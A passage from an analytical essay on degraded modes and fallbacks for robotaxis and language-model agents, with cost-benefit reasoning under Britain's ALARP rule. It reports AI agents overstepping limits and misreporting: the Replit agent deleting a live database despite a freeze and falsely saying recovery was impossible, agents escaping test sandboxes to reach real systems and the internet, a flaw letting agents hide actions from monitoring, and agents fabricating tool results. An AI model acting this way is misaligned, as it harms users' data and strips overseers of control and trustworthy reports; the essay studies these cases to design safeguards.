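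**Circuit breakers.** A software circuit breaker runs in the program that makes the requests. After several requests fail or go unanswered, the program stops sending them for a while and does something simpler. It then sends a single trial request and resumes only if that succeeds. A car could similarly stop waiting for a reply after 30 seconds and look for a safe place to park. If every car used the same timer, they would all try again at once and recreate the surge, so designers add a random delay to each. The cars may also compete for the same parking spaces.

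### When people are the last fallback

All of these remedies leave some cars for people to deal with, and evidence from San Francisco suggests that people may not be able to do so quickly. Ambulance staff first called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. These calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

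There had been a warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline while the city's emergency center was active. The calls lasted 38 minutes in total and got no effective response. SFMTA reports that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

First responders can also move a car themselves, but they may first have to try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't reposition the car, the company can let the responders drive it. Waymo told the hearing that it had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders through an online program, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".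 Waymo agreed that this shouldn't be the norm.

Training rescuers doesn't ensure that they will be available when the cars stop. The blackout that stopped the cars also raised 911 calls by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%. This was a common-cause failure, because the same blackout stranded the cars and created other emergencies for the people who were supposed to rescue them.

These records show how long it took to reach somebody who could help, but not how well that person judged the situation. Even an almost immediate connection may be too slow in a crash, as it was in the Cruise accident. Remote help suits a car that can wait safely, and a designer who relies on it must plan for a long wait.

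SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans scaled to each company's fleet size, and to make companies test them in exercises with city agencies. Koopman and Cummings also favor extra permit conditions for large fleets. The queue calculation supports this, because a fleet 10 times larger with 10 times as many assistants would have the same waiting times but would still put 10 times as many stopped cars on the same streets.

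Even after Waymo's changes, its cars were involved in gridlock again on July 4, 2026, during the city's holiday celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### The Wuhan stoppage

The backlog in San Francisco built up over about an hour, but in Wuhan, on March 31, 2026, many cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, seem to have stopped almost together. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 vehicles were affected.

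Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the door but stayed inside because of the traffic, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He couldn't reach customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause.

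Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A Chinese column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a minimal-risk strategy that stopped the cars where they were. But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in late July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause.

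If Zhu is right, the Wuhan fleet had a single point of failure that San Francisco's didn't. Triage and extra remote assistants are useless without a connection, so crews have to go out to the cars. If 100 cars stop at once and 10 crews each need 20 minutes per car, the last passenger waits 200 minutes. The only quick remedy is for each car to get itself out of traffic without outside help. According to the same column, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires the driving system to find a reasonable response with its onboard equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

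China also paused new robotaxi licenses across the industry in April and resumed issuing them after a safety review that ended in late June, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Apollo Go was back in parts of Wuhan by August 3, about four months after the stoppage.

### Withdrawing a fleet from freeways

An operator can also put a whole fleet into a degraded mode without stopping it. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo, which had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, then suspended them in its other markets too, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Rides on city streets and freeway tests outside California with specialists behind the wheel continued.

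Two incidents had prompted the ban. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo says the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

A fleet-wide restriction suits this kind of error because cars that run the same software can all make it. A car that doesn't detect a closed lane won't request help, so adding more assistants wouldn't catch the error. Removing freeways from the operational design domain prevents the error without anyone having to detect it. It also puts little strain on shared resources, because the operator can plan new trips on other roads and no car has to stop in a freeway lane.

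The difficult part was deciding when to resume freeway rides. Waymo had voluntarily paused them in May to improve its software around construction zones, as Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported. It resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and by November its cars were driving into construction zones again. Waymo decided when to end the first pause, but the California restriction remains until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

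An outside check is useful here because the more a degraded mode costs an operator, the stronger its incentive to accept weak evidence that the problem is gone. Staying off freeways is expensive for Waymo. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Koopman told The New York Times that airport trips account for a huge part of the value Waymo could gain, and that reaching San Francisco's airport on surface streets is possible but "not a lot of fun".

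## Degraded modes for agents built on language models

Waymo could take its cars off the freeway and keep them driving on city streets. Restricting an agent in a similar way takes more planning. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it read files, run code, send messages or change records.

A parked car is usually in a safe state, but an agent has no equivalent. If someone halts it after it has charged a traveler's card but before it has booked her room, she has paid for a room she doesn't have until someone corrects the records. Programs the agent started may also keep running after it stops. Few of its tasks have the verified fallback that Simplex requires, because engineers can't prove, for example, that a program will answer every customer's email correctly. But most agent tasks, unlike driving, can wait an hour,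 which gives people time to fix a problem properly.

### Taking away function in stages

Designers can choose among at least five modes, listed here in rough order of how much function the agent loses.

| Mode | What the agent can still do | Typical trigger | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | The whole task, perhaps less well | A safeguard flags the request, or the main model is unavailable | Ordinary mistakes, which may become more common |
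| Spending or time cap | Anything, up to the limit | The running total nears the limit | Any harm that fits under the cap; a task cut off halfway |
| Drafts for approval | Prepare changes for a person to carry out or reject | An action is costly, ambiguous or hard to undo | A person who approves without reading |
| Read-only access | Search, read and report | Records disagree, or the company has frozen changes | Leaks of what the agent reads; bad advice that people follow |
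| Full stop | Nothing | A suspected breach, or a monitor that has stopped working | Half-finished tasks and programs still running |

A cap limits the loss without anyone having to know what went wrong. It has to apply to the running total, because a limit of $500 per payment would still allow 20 payments of $400. An agent stopped by a hard limit just after paying for a room can neither finish the booking nor reverse it. Designers can avoid this by adding a second, lower limit, at perhaps 80% of the budget. Past that limit, the agent may finish or undo its current task but not start another.

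OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call against an approved scope before it runs. The software should hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human review and, if no review is available, "fail closed" by blocking the action. The approval also has to cover the exact action. If the agent drafts a $600 payment and the price rises to $900 before anyone reviews it, the software should request approval again.

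Read-only access should come from permissions in the database or file system, not from an instruction that the model may fail to follow. To stop an agent completely, the operator has to halt the model, withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys, and cancel any jobs it scheduled.

### Falling back to a weaker model

AI companies routinely use the mildest of these modes. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If they flag a request as potentially risky cybersecurity work, such as writing an exploit, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers it. The classifiers also check web pages and files that the model reads, so something the user never typed can trigger the switch. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches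 back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

Unlike the fallbacks for cars and aircraft, Anthropic's uses a weaker model because the stronger one might be too capable at dangerous work. Nobody has proved that the weaker model works correctly, and it may be less reliable than the stronger one on ordinary tasks. The fallback therefore protects against misuse but does little to prevent mistakes such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

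The thresholds produce some false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said it had set the model's safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which falls back to GPT-5.2. Some checks applied to a whole account, and affected users could regain the stronger model by joining a program that verifies their identity. OpenAI planned to move most checks to individual requests, which would make a false alarm much less disruptive for the user.

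Switching to a weaker model is harder in the middle of an agent's task. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a classifier can interrupt the model while it is writing a tool call, leaving an unusable fragment that the developer's software has to drop before continuing. If several agents share a job, only the one whose request was blocked moves to the weaker model. Developers using Claude's API must request the fallback in every call, which is easy to forget in the code for a retry button. Even when they request it, the fallback model may be overloaded, in which case the agent gets a refusal and needs another plan.

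*Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks, gives some idea of how well agents perform after a switch between models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. When safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of tasks. These figures don't isolate the effect of switching, because the diverted tasks were mostly about science and may have been harder or easier than the rest. The evaluators had to search separate logs to learn which model had done the work. A company investigating an agent's mistake would have the same problem unless it had recorded every switch.

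### A booking that fails halfway

Suppose an agent is booking a $600 hotel room for an employee. It has to hold a room, charge the company card, confirm the reservation, update the travel records and email the itinerary. The request to charge the card times out.

When a payment request times out, an agent booking a hotel room can't tell whether the payment went through. The request may never have arrived, or the payment company may have taken the money but its reply was lost. Suppose this happens in 100 of 10,000 bookings, and the payment went through in half of those. Always retrying would charge 50 customers twice, while always giving up would leave those customers charged but without a room.

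The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. The booking software attaches a unique key to each payment, such as "trip 4127, charge 1", and the payment company stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the company returns the stored result instead of charging the card a second time. The agent can then safely retry all 100 payments. Ordinary software has to generate the key and keep it the same for every attempt, because if the model wrote a new key each time, each retry would create a new payment.

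The software should also record the task's progress in checkpoints stored outside the model. It writes an entry before and after each step. If the agent crashes during a charge, its replacement finds the entry "about to charge, trip 4127, charge 1" with no result after it. That entry identifies the step in doubt and the key to reuse.

Now suppose the retry succeeds, but the hold on the room has expired and the hotel is full. The agent can look for another hotel. If it finds none, it has to reverse the earlier steps with compensating actions, which are new actions that cancel the effects of old ones.

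| Step | How to make it safe to repeat | Compensating action | What is left afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the room | Use a key | Release the hold or let it expire | Nothing |
| Charge the card | Use a key | Refund | A charge and a refund on the statement; perhaps days without the money |
| Confirm the reservation | Use a key | Cancel | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
| Update the travel records | Set trip 4127 to "confirmed" instead of adding a new line | Set it to "canceled" | A history of both entries |
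| Email the itinerary | Check the record of sent messages first | Send a correction | An employee who may already have acted on it |

In this case the agent refunds the card and marks the trip as canceled. The refund can time out too, so it needs its own key, and a person should take over after several failed attempts. At the end, the payment company, the hotel and the travel records all show that there is no booking. This state is consistent, although it isn't quite the one the task started from.

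Restoring a backup would be the wrong remedy here because it returns one system to an earlier state without changing the others. If the company reset its travel database to that morning's copy, it would erase its own record of the payment while the payment company still had the money.

The order of an agent's steps affects how likely a sudden stop is to cause damage. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to book a hotel room, and it charges the card first and then spends four minutes comparing rooms before confirming the booking. A stop at a random moment has a 40% chance of falling between payment and confirmation. If the agent compares rooms first and confirms the booking five seconds after paying, the chance is below 1%.

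Temporary holds are even better because they expire by themselves if the agent stops. A hotel can hold a room, and a card company can set money aside without taking it. Only the final confirmation then needs the more elaborate protection.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Some actions have effects that no later action can fully undo. A company can apologize for a mistaken email, but it can't make the recipient forget a confidential salary. A developer can withdraw a faulty software package, but any copies already downloaded will keep running.

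These actions should come last in a task, after every step that might fail, and they are the best candidates for human approval. A delay can also help. If outgoing email waits in a queue for 10 minutes, anyone who notices a mistake before then can still delete the message. But the delay has to be longer than people take to notice. Carlucci and colleagues found review times of roughly 30 minutes in AI companies' public documents. At that speed, an email held for 10 minutes would usually be sent before anybody looked.

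### How well agents recover from failed tools

Developers often let the agent decide whether to retry, undo or stop after a tool fails, and several studies from 2026 suggest that this is risky.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) inserted one fault into each task from a standard benchmark for tool use and compared the results with the same model's results without the fault. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), agents in that study called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. Repeated calls are harmless if the tool only looks something up, but if it charges a card, only the payment key protects the customer from repeat charges. In another benchmark, AgentChaos, faults in the connection to the language model lowered the share of tasks agents completed on a single attempt by up to 50 percentage points. Both figures are the worst reported, so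 typical results were better.

Agents also sometimes invent a result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that this can happen even when the agent has received an error message from the failed tool. If a tool fails silently, for example by returning only part of a list, the agent gets no error message at all. The study therefore proposes a monitor that bases recovery on what the tools returned instead of on the agent's reflections. For the hotel room, this means asking the hotel whether the reservation exists before telling the employee that it does.

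Advice in the prompt doesn't reliably help agents recover from tool errors. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected such errors while agents updated files and issues in an isolated copy of GitLab, a code management platform. The main experiment, planned for 1,944 runs, compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder. Advice lowered the success rate by 8.33 percentage points in one of three comparisons. The changes in the other two were 0.00 and +1.06 points, but missing results make both inconclusive.

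Agents did better with a revised set of instructions, reaching the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs (84%) on six related tasks, compared with 142 of 192 (74%) with neutral feedback. In an earlier test of the revised instructions, the improvement came from GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, while the newer models Sol and Claude already completed every case where recovery was possible. The prompts supplied the text the agents had to enter, so the tasks were simpler than much real work. Newer models may need less advice about visible errors, but these results provide little evidence about silent ones.

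In October 2026, *Same Error, Different Recovery* surveyed software that runs language models or routes requests to them, and found none that rewrote or annotated failed tool results to help the agent recover. For now, each developer has to build this protection.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

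Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in 11 all-caps warnings. But the freeze existed only as instructions to the model, and SaaStr says users had no way to enforce one on Replit. The app also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. The agent could therefore reach the live records while working on the code.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reproduces his posts of July 18, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025), however, reported that he recovered the data "manually", and a partly AI-generated entry in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent. Lemkin's posts are the better evidence, and SaaStr's later account also calls the recovery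 successful, though it doesn't give the number of restored records.

By the time of the deletion, Replit had offered a way to recover the database for about two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described in May how Replit's checkpoints saved the database along with the code. The database service typically kept up to seven days of history, so it also helped that Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about rollbacks. Operators should therefore have recovery instructions that don't come from the agent, and should test them before they need them.

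The agent's explanation of its behavior deserves little weight. Press reports repeated its statement that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. A language model can produce such a statement whether or not it describes the cause, and this agent had just given a false answer about the backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. SaaStr pointed out that this mode wouldn't enforce a freeze while the agent was making changes. The separation is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on what the model does. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *GURU* that control over an agent requires a check that can refuse an action, and that asking the model to be careful is not enough.

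According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that option covers only the development database. Restoring production data is a separate procedure. A user who rolls back only the code may find that the old program can't read the newer data.

### When isolation fails

Separating the databases is a form of isolation, the closest thing a software agent has to a physical safe state. If an agent can reach only copies and practice systems, its mistakes can't affect anyone outside. Developers rely on isolation when they test agents' cybersecurity abilities.

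In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet from misconfigured test environments during some of its own cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three real organizations. The company found this by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI暂停工具调用训练*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Google disclosed a similar case involving its Gemini model, in a test that another company ran.

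An action that is harmless against a practice system can do real damage outside it, so whether a behavior is acceptable may depend on a network setting. Rare mistakes in such settings matter because there are so many runs. If one environment in 10,000 were misconfigured (an illustrative rate), 140,000 runs would include about 14 without proper isolation. Shared settings would make this worse, because one error could expose thousands of runs at once.

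Operators can test isolation before each run by having a simple program inside the environment try to contact an outside address. The run starts only if the attempt fails. This check doesn't depend on the agent, but it covers only the routes its designers thought of.

### OpenAI's pause of tool use

In September 2026, OpenAI put its most capable models into a degraded mode across the company. On September 20, an agent in a training exercise had bypassed restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Monitoring raised an alert, but an automatic shutoff failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

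That was slow by the standard OpenAI had described a month earlier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity after a likely serious violation unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Like the ban on freeway driving, this removed the part of the operating domain where the failure had occurred, but it also stopped much work that had nothing wrong with it.

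OpenAI said it would resume training only after validating that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming of the system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident, but with internet access barred. It therefore ran under narrower conditions than before, as when a car resumes driving at a lower speed.

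It had restored access in similar stages after earlier incidents. In the summer, Help Net Security reported, it first restored a limited way of running code and assessed other work case by case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. Before allowing limited use again, the company added tests based on the observed failures and monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

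OpenAI itself decided when it had met its conditions for ending the September pause, as Waymo did with its first freeway pause. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

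## Weighing the cost of protection against its benefit

Every safeguard has costs, as OpenAI's pause did, and some cost more than the harm they prevent. To decide whether a safeguard is worth having, a company has to measure its costs and benefits in the same unit, usually money per year.

### What a safeguard costs

The price of the parts is the easiest cost to find. The others take more work, and some never appear in the company's accounts.

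| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A pressure sensor in each train door; a spare power supply in each car |
| Engineering | Writing the fallback's software and fitting it into the vehicle |
| Validation | Testing the fallback and every switch into and out of it, then repeating the tests after each change |
| Lost performance | A car that crawls along without its lidar; an agent that waits for approval |
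| Nuisance trips | A train that stays at the platform because a shadow looks like a passenger |
| New hazards | A robotaxi that pulls over with a person underneath it |
| Costs moved to others | Firefighters who have to move a stopped car; passengers on the bus behind it |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has guidance on safeguards that endanger other people. One case it covers is a safeguard that moves the same danger from one group to another. For example, a fan that removes fumes from a workshop may blow them into the street. Under the guidance, the company should subtract the harm in the street from the benefit in the workshop.

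In the other case, the safeguard creates a different danger. Builders fit platforms to scaffolding to catch falling objects before they hit passers-by, but the workers who fit the platforms might fall. The company has to control that risk separately. If the new risk is still greater than the old one when both are properly controlled, the company shouldn't use the safeguard.

A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure belongs to the second case. Stopping avoids some collisions but may block an ambulance, which endangers different people in a different way. Under HSE's approach, the operator would first have to reduce the blocking, for example by parking the car out of the way, and then compare the remaining danger from blocking with the collisions that stopping prevents.

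### The calculation

Let *p₀* be the yearly probability of a serious accident without the safeguard and *p₁* the probability with it. Let *L* be the loss from one accident, *C* the safeguard's yearly cost and *N* the yearly cost of nuisance trips. The net benefit per year is

(*p₀* − *p₁*)*L* − *C* − *N*

*C* covers hardware, engineering, validation and lost performance, with one-off spending spread over the years of use. If the safeguard can cause the same kind of accident it is meant to prevent, that risk raises *p₁*. Any other harm it causes, including harm to outsiders, needs a separate term.

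Suppose a fallback costs $2 million a year, plus $1 million a year in nuisance stops, and cuts the yearly probability of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.1%. The reduction is worth 0.9% of $500 million, or $4.5 million a year, so the fallback yields a net gain of $1.5 million a year.

The least certain number in this calculation is *p₁*, because it depends on the fallback working when the main system has failed. If some failures affect both systems and this halves the expected reduction in risk, the accident probability falls only to 0.55%. The reduction is then worth $2.25 million a year, and the fallback costs $0.75 million a year more than it saves. To break even, it must deliver at least two-thirds of the reduction its designers promised.

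The starting probability *p₀* is hardly better known. If the fallback prevents 90% of accidents, it pays for itself only when *p₀* is above about 0.67%. A company that has operated for 10 years without an accident can't tell from its record whether its *p₀* is above that threshold, because the 95% upper bound on its yearly accident probability is still 26%.

Nuisance trips can also reduce the benefit, because staff may switch the safeguard off in response, as the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system feared. Suppose the fallback in the example is off for a third of the time. The cost of nuisance stops falls to $0.67 million, but the reduction in risk is worth only $3 million, so the net gain shrinks from $1.5 million to $0.33 million.

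The answer also depends on whose loss *L* measures. A company worth $200 million can't lose $500 million, since it would go bankrupt first. For its owners, the reduction in risk is worth 0.9% of $200 million, or $1.8 million, so the fallback appears to lose them $1.2 million a year. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $300 million. The company could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still reject a fallback that benefits society overall. This is one reason regulators don't leave the calculation entirely to the company.

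Timing also matters because a company pays for most of the engineering before it gets any of the benefit. Analysts allow for this by discounting, which gives less weight to later amounts. HSE uses a rate of 3.5% a year for costs but an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits, because people are thought to value safety more as they become richer. Over 10 years, a benefit of $4.5 million a year is worth about $42 million at 1.5% and $39 million at 3.5%.

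### As low as reasonably practicable

British law favors safety in this comparison. Companies must reduce many risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The main precedent is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The owner may refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

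HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses this as a ratio. Analysts divide the cost of a measure by its benefit and compare the result with a disproportion factor, the highest ratio they can justify. In the pessimistic version of the example, the fallback costs $3 million a year and brings $2.25 million of benefit, a ratio of 1.33. With an illustrative factor of 2, the company must still install the fallback, even though its cost exceeds its benefit by $0.75 million a year. The company could refuse only if the benefit fell below $1.5 million, a third of what the designers promised.

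HSE has no formula for the factor. In evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, it suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its nuclear inspectors use these figures as a starting point. A factor of 2 is therefore at the bottom of the range. If a fleet posed a high risk to the public, its operator might have to spend up to $22.5 million a year to gain the same $2.25 million of benefit.

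A ratio slightly above the factor isn't conclusive either, because the inputs are uncertain. According to the checklist, some of them may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the analysts have already used the most cautious values, the ratio in the example would have to exceed 6, not just 2, for the case for refusal to be compelling. The benefit would then have to be below $0.5 million, a ninth of what the designers promised.

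HSE also restricts what a company may count as a cost. A company may include nuisance stops, because they are a continuing loss of production caused by the safeguard. It must leave out costs to other people, so a rail company can't use passengers' lost time as a reason to reject a door sensor. A company also can't argue that it is unable to afford a safeguard, since HSE holds rich and poor companies to the same standard.

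HSE normally subtracts the value of avoided damage from the cost of a safety measure instead of adding it to the safety benefit. Suppose $200 million of the $500 million loss is damage to the operator's own property and the rest is harm to people. In the pessimistic version, the safety benefit is 0.45% of $300 million, or $1.35 million. The avoided damage is worth $0.9 million, which reduces the cost from $3 million to $2.1 million, so the ratio of cost to safety benefit rises from 1.33 to 1.56. The company must still install the fallback, but by a smaller margin, because the disproportion factor gives more weight to harm to people than to property damage.

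ORR tells rail companies to judge each precaution at the level of the activity or piece of equipment that could hurt somebody. If a sensor is worth its price on one train door, an operator can't reject it because fitting all 1,000 of its doors would be expensive. HSE also expects a company that can't justify a measure everywhere to consider it where the risk is highest or the cost lowest. For example, an operator might fit extra cameras only at curved platforms, where staff can't see the whole train.

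#### Choosing between two fallbacks

The answer under ALARP is less obvious when a company can choose between several safeguards. Suppose a second fallback costs $8 million a year, including nuisance stops, and cuts the accident probability to 0.01%. The reduction is worth $4.95 million, so the first fallback clearly has the better expected value.

For an existing system, HSE says to compare each option with the present situation. The company should choose the option that leaves the least risk, as long as its cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Compared with the present situation, the second fallback costs 1.62 times its benefit. That is below a disproportion factor of 2, so with that factor the company should install it.

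For a new installation, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. If the first fallback is good practice, the second is judged by what it adds, which is $0.45 million of benefit for another $5 million. The extra cost is about 11 times the extra benefit, so the company could probably refuse the second fallback.

At the same prices, the better fallback could therefore be compulsory on an old vehicle and optional on a new one. This seems backwards, since HSE generally accepts more remaining risk in old plants than in new ones. Comparing each option with the next cheapest would avoid the problem by showing what the extra $5 million buys.

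HSE expects most companies to avoid such calculations by following established good practice. A cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument in an ALARP case, and a company can't use one to undermine existing standards or justify an intolerable risk. The calculation is most useful where good practice doesn't exist or is out of date. This is true of many uses of AI components, for which engineers also have the least data to put into the formula.

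### Whether the disproportion should have to be gross

Critics say the British test demands too much. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law, which requires an employer to do only what is reasonably practicable. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking instead whether a measure is proportionate. Nail is not a neutral source, because Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed essentially the same test to the taskforce.

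The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that a bias toward safety can lead companies to spend a lot for almost no benefit. It cites a regulatory target of 0.02 millisieverts for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives the public. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government says the target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit, and that the resulting delays also do harm because nuclear plants provide low-carbon power.

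In March 2026 the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, consult by the summer and finish any changes by the end of the year. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains what the taskforce wanted in place of that test. Companies would consider the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, relevant policy guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. In July the commentary still described this as a proposal and warned that it could affect every high-hazard industry under the same law.

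The change could matter for the fallback in the example, which costs $3 million for $2.25 million of benefit. That ratio of 1.33 is too low to be grossly disproportionate, but a company could argue that it is disproportionate in the ordinary sense. An operator could also argue that a safeguard that keeps driverless cars off a road prevents a desirable activity.

The government's radiation example is a good objection to spending money on negligible risks, but a weaker one to the factor itself, which HSE already allows to shrink as the risk gets smaller. HSE also uses the bias to partly make up for imprecise estimates. Without it, an operator that overestimated how well its fallback worked would have less margin for error.

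### Three ways to decide

ALARP adjusts the result of an expected-value calculation, but there are other ways to choose. Suppose the company in the example has a third option, which is to suspend the service at a cost of $20 million a year in lost business.

| Option | Yearly cost | Accident probability | Expected yearly cost, including accidents | Cost in the worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without the fallback | $0 | 1% | $5 million | $500 million |
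| Run with the fallback | $3 million | 0.1% | $3.5 million | $503 million |
| Suspend the service | $20 million | 0% | $20 million | $20 million |

A company that wants to minimize expected cost would choose the fallback. One that wants to minimize the worst possible loss would suspend the service. A company that treats safety as a fixed constraint might require an accident probability of at most 0.2% a year and choose the cheapest option that meets that limit, which is again the fallback.

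If shared causes halve the fallback's benefit, the expected cost of running the service with it rises to $5.75 million and the probability of an accident rises to 0.55%. The company that follows expected value would now run the service without the fallback and accept a higher risk of an accident, while the company with the fixed limit would have to suspend the service.

#### Expected value

The argument for deciding by expected value is that safety budgets are limited. If a company spends $3 million to prevent $1 million of harm, it can't spend that money where it would prevent $10 million of harm. A company that consistently decides by expected value prevents the most harm for what it spends, at least if its estimates are right.

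The main objection to this weighing is that it depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate for rare, poorly understood disasters. In an HSE example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and its estimated probability is one in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth only £9,283 at 2003 values. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, which requires the company to spend up to 10 times the benefit, the limit is about £93,000. If the true probability is one in 1,000, the limit rises to £9.3 million. Very few plants have records long enough for analysts to tell which probability is right.

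Analysts who disagree about a probability can average their estimates, but the average depends mostly on how much weight they give to the most pessimistic one. Suppose the accident probability in the fallback example is either 1% or 0.01% a year, and the fallback prevents 90% of accidents. If the analysts think both values equally likely, the fallback's benefit is $2.27 million, so it isn't worth its $3 million cost. If they give the higher value a 70% chance, the benefit is $3.16 million and the fallback is worth having. Ten years without an accident would lower the odds of the higher value by less than 10%, so experience is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

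A disproportion factor of 2 makes the decision less fragile. The company would then install the fallback as long as it thought the higher probability had at least about a one-in-three chance of being correct.

Expected value also treats one accident that kills 10 people as no worse than 10 accidents that kill one person each. HSE says that society is more averse to the single large accident and that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect this. This matters for AI components because copies of one model can make the same mistake across a whole fleet.

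#### Minimizing the worst outcome

This rule requires only a list of outcomes and their severity, not their probabilities. That makes it attractive when the harm is irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability. OpenAI's researchers reasoned similarly in their worst-case study of gpt-oss.

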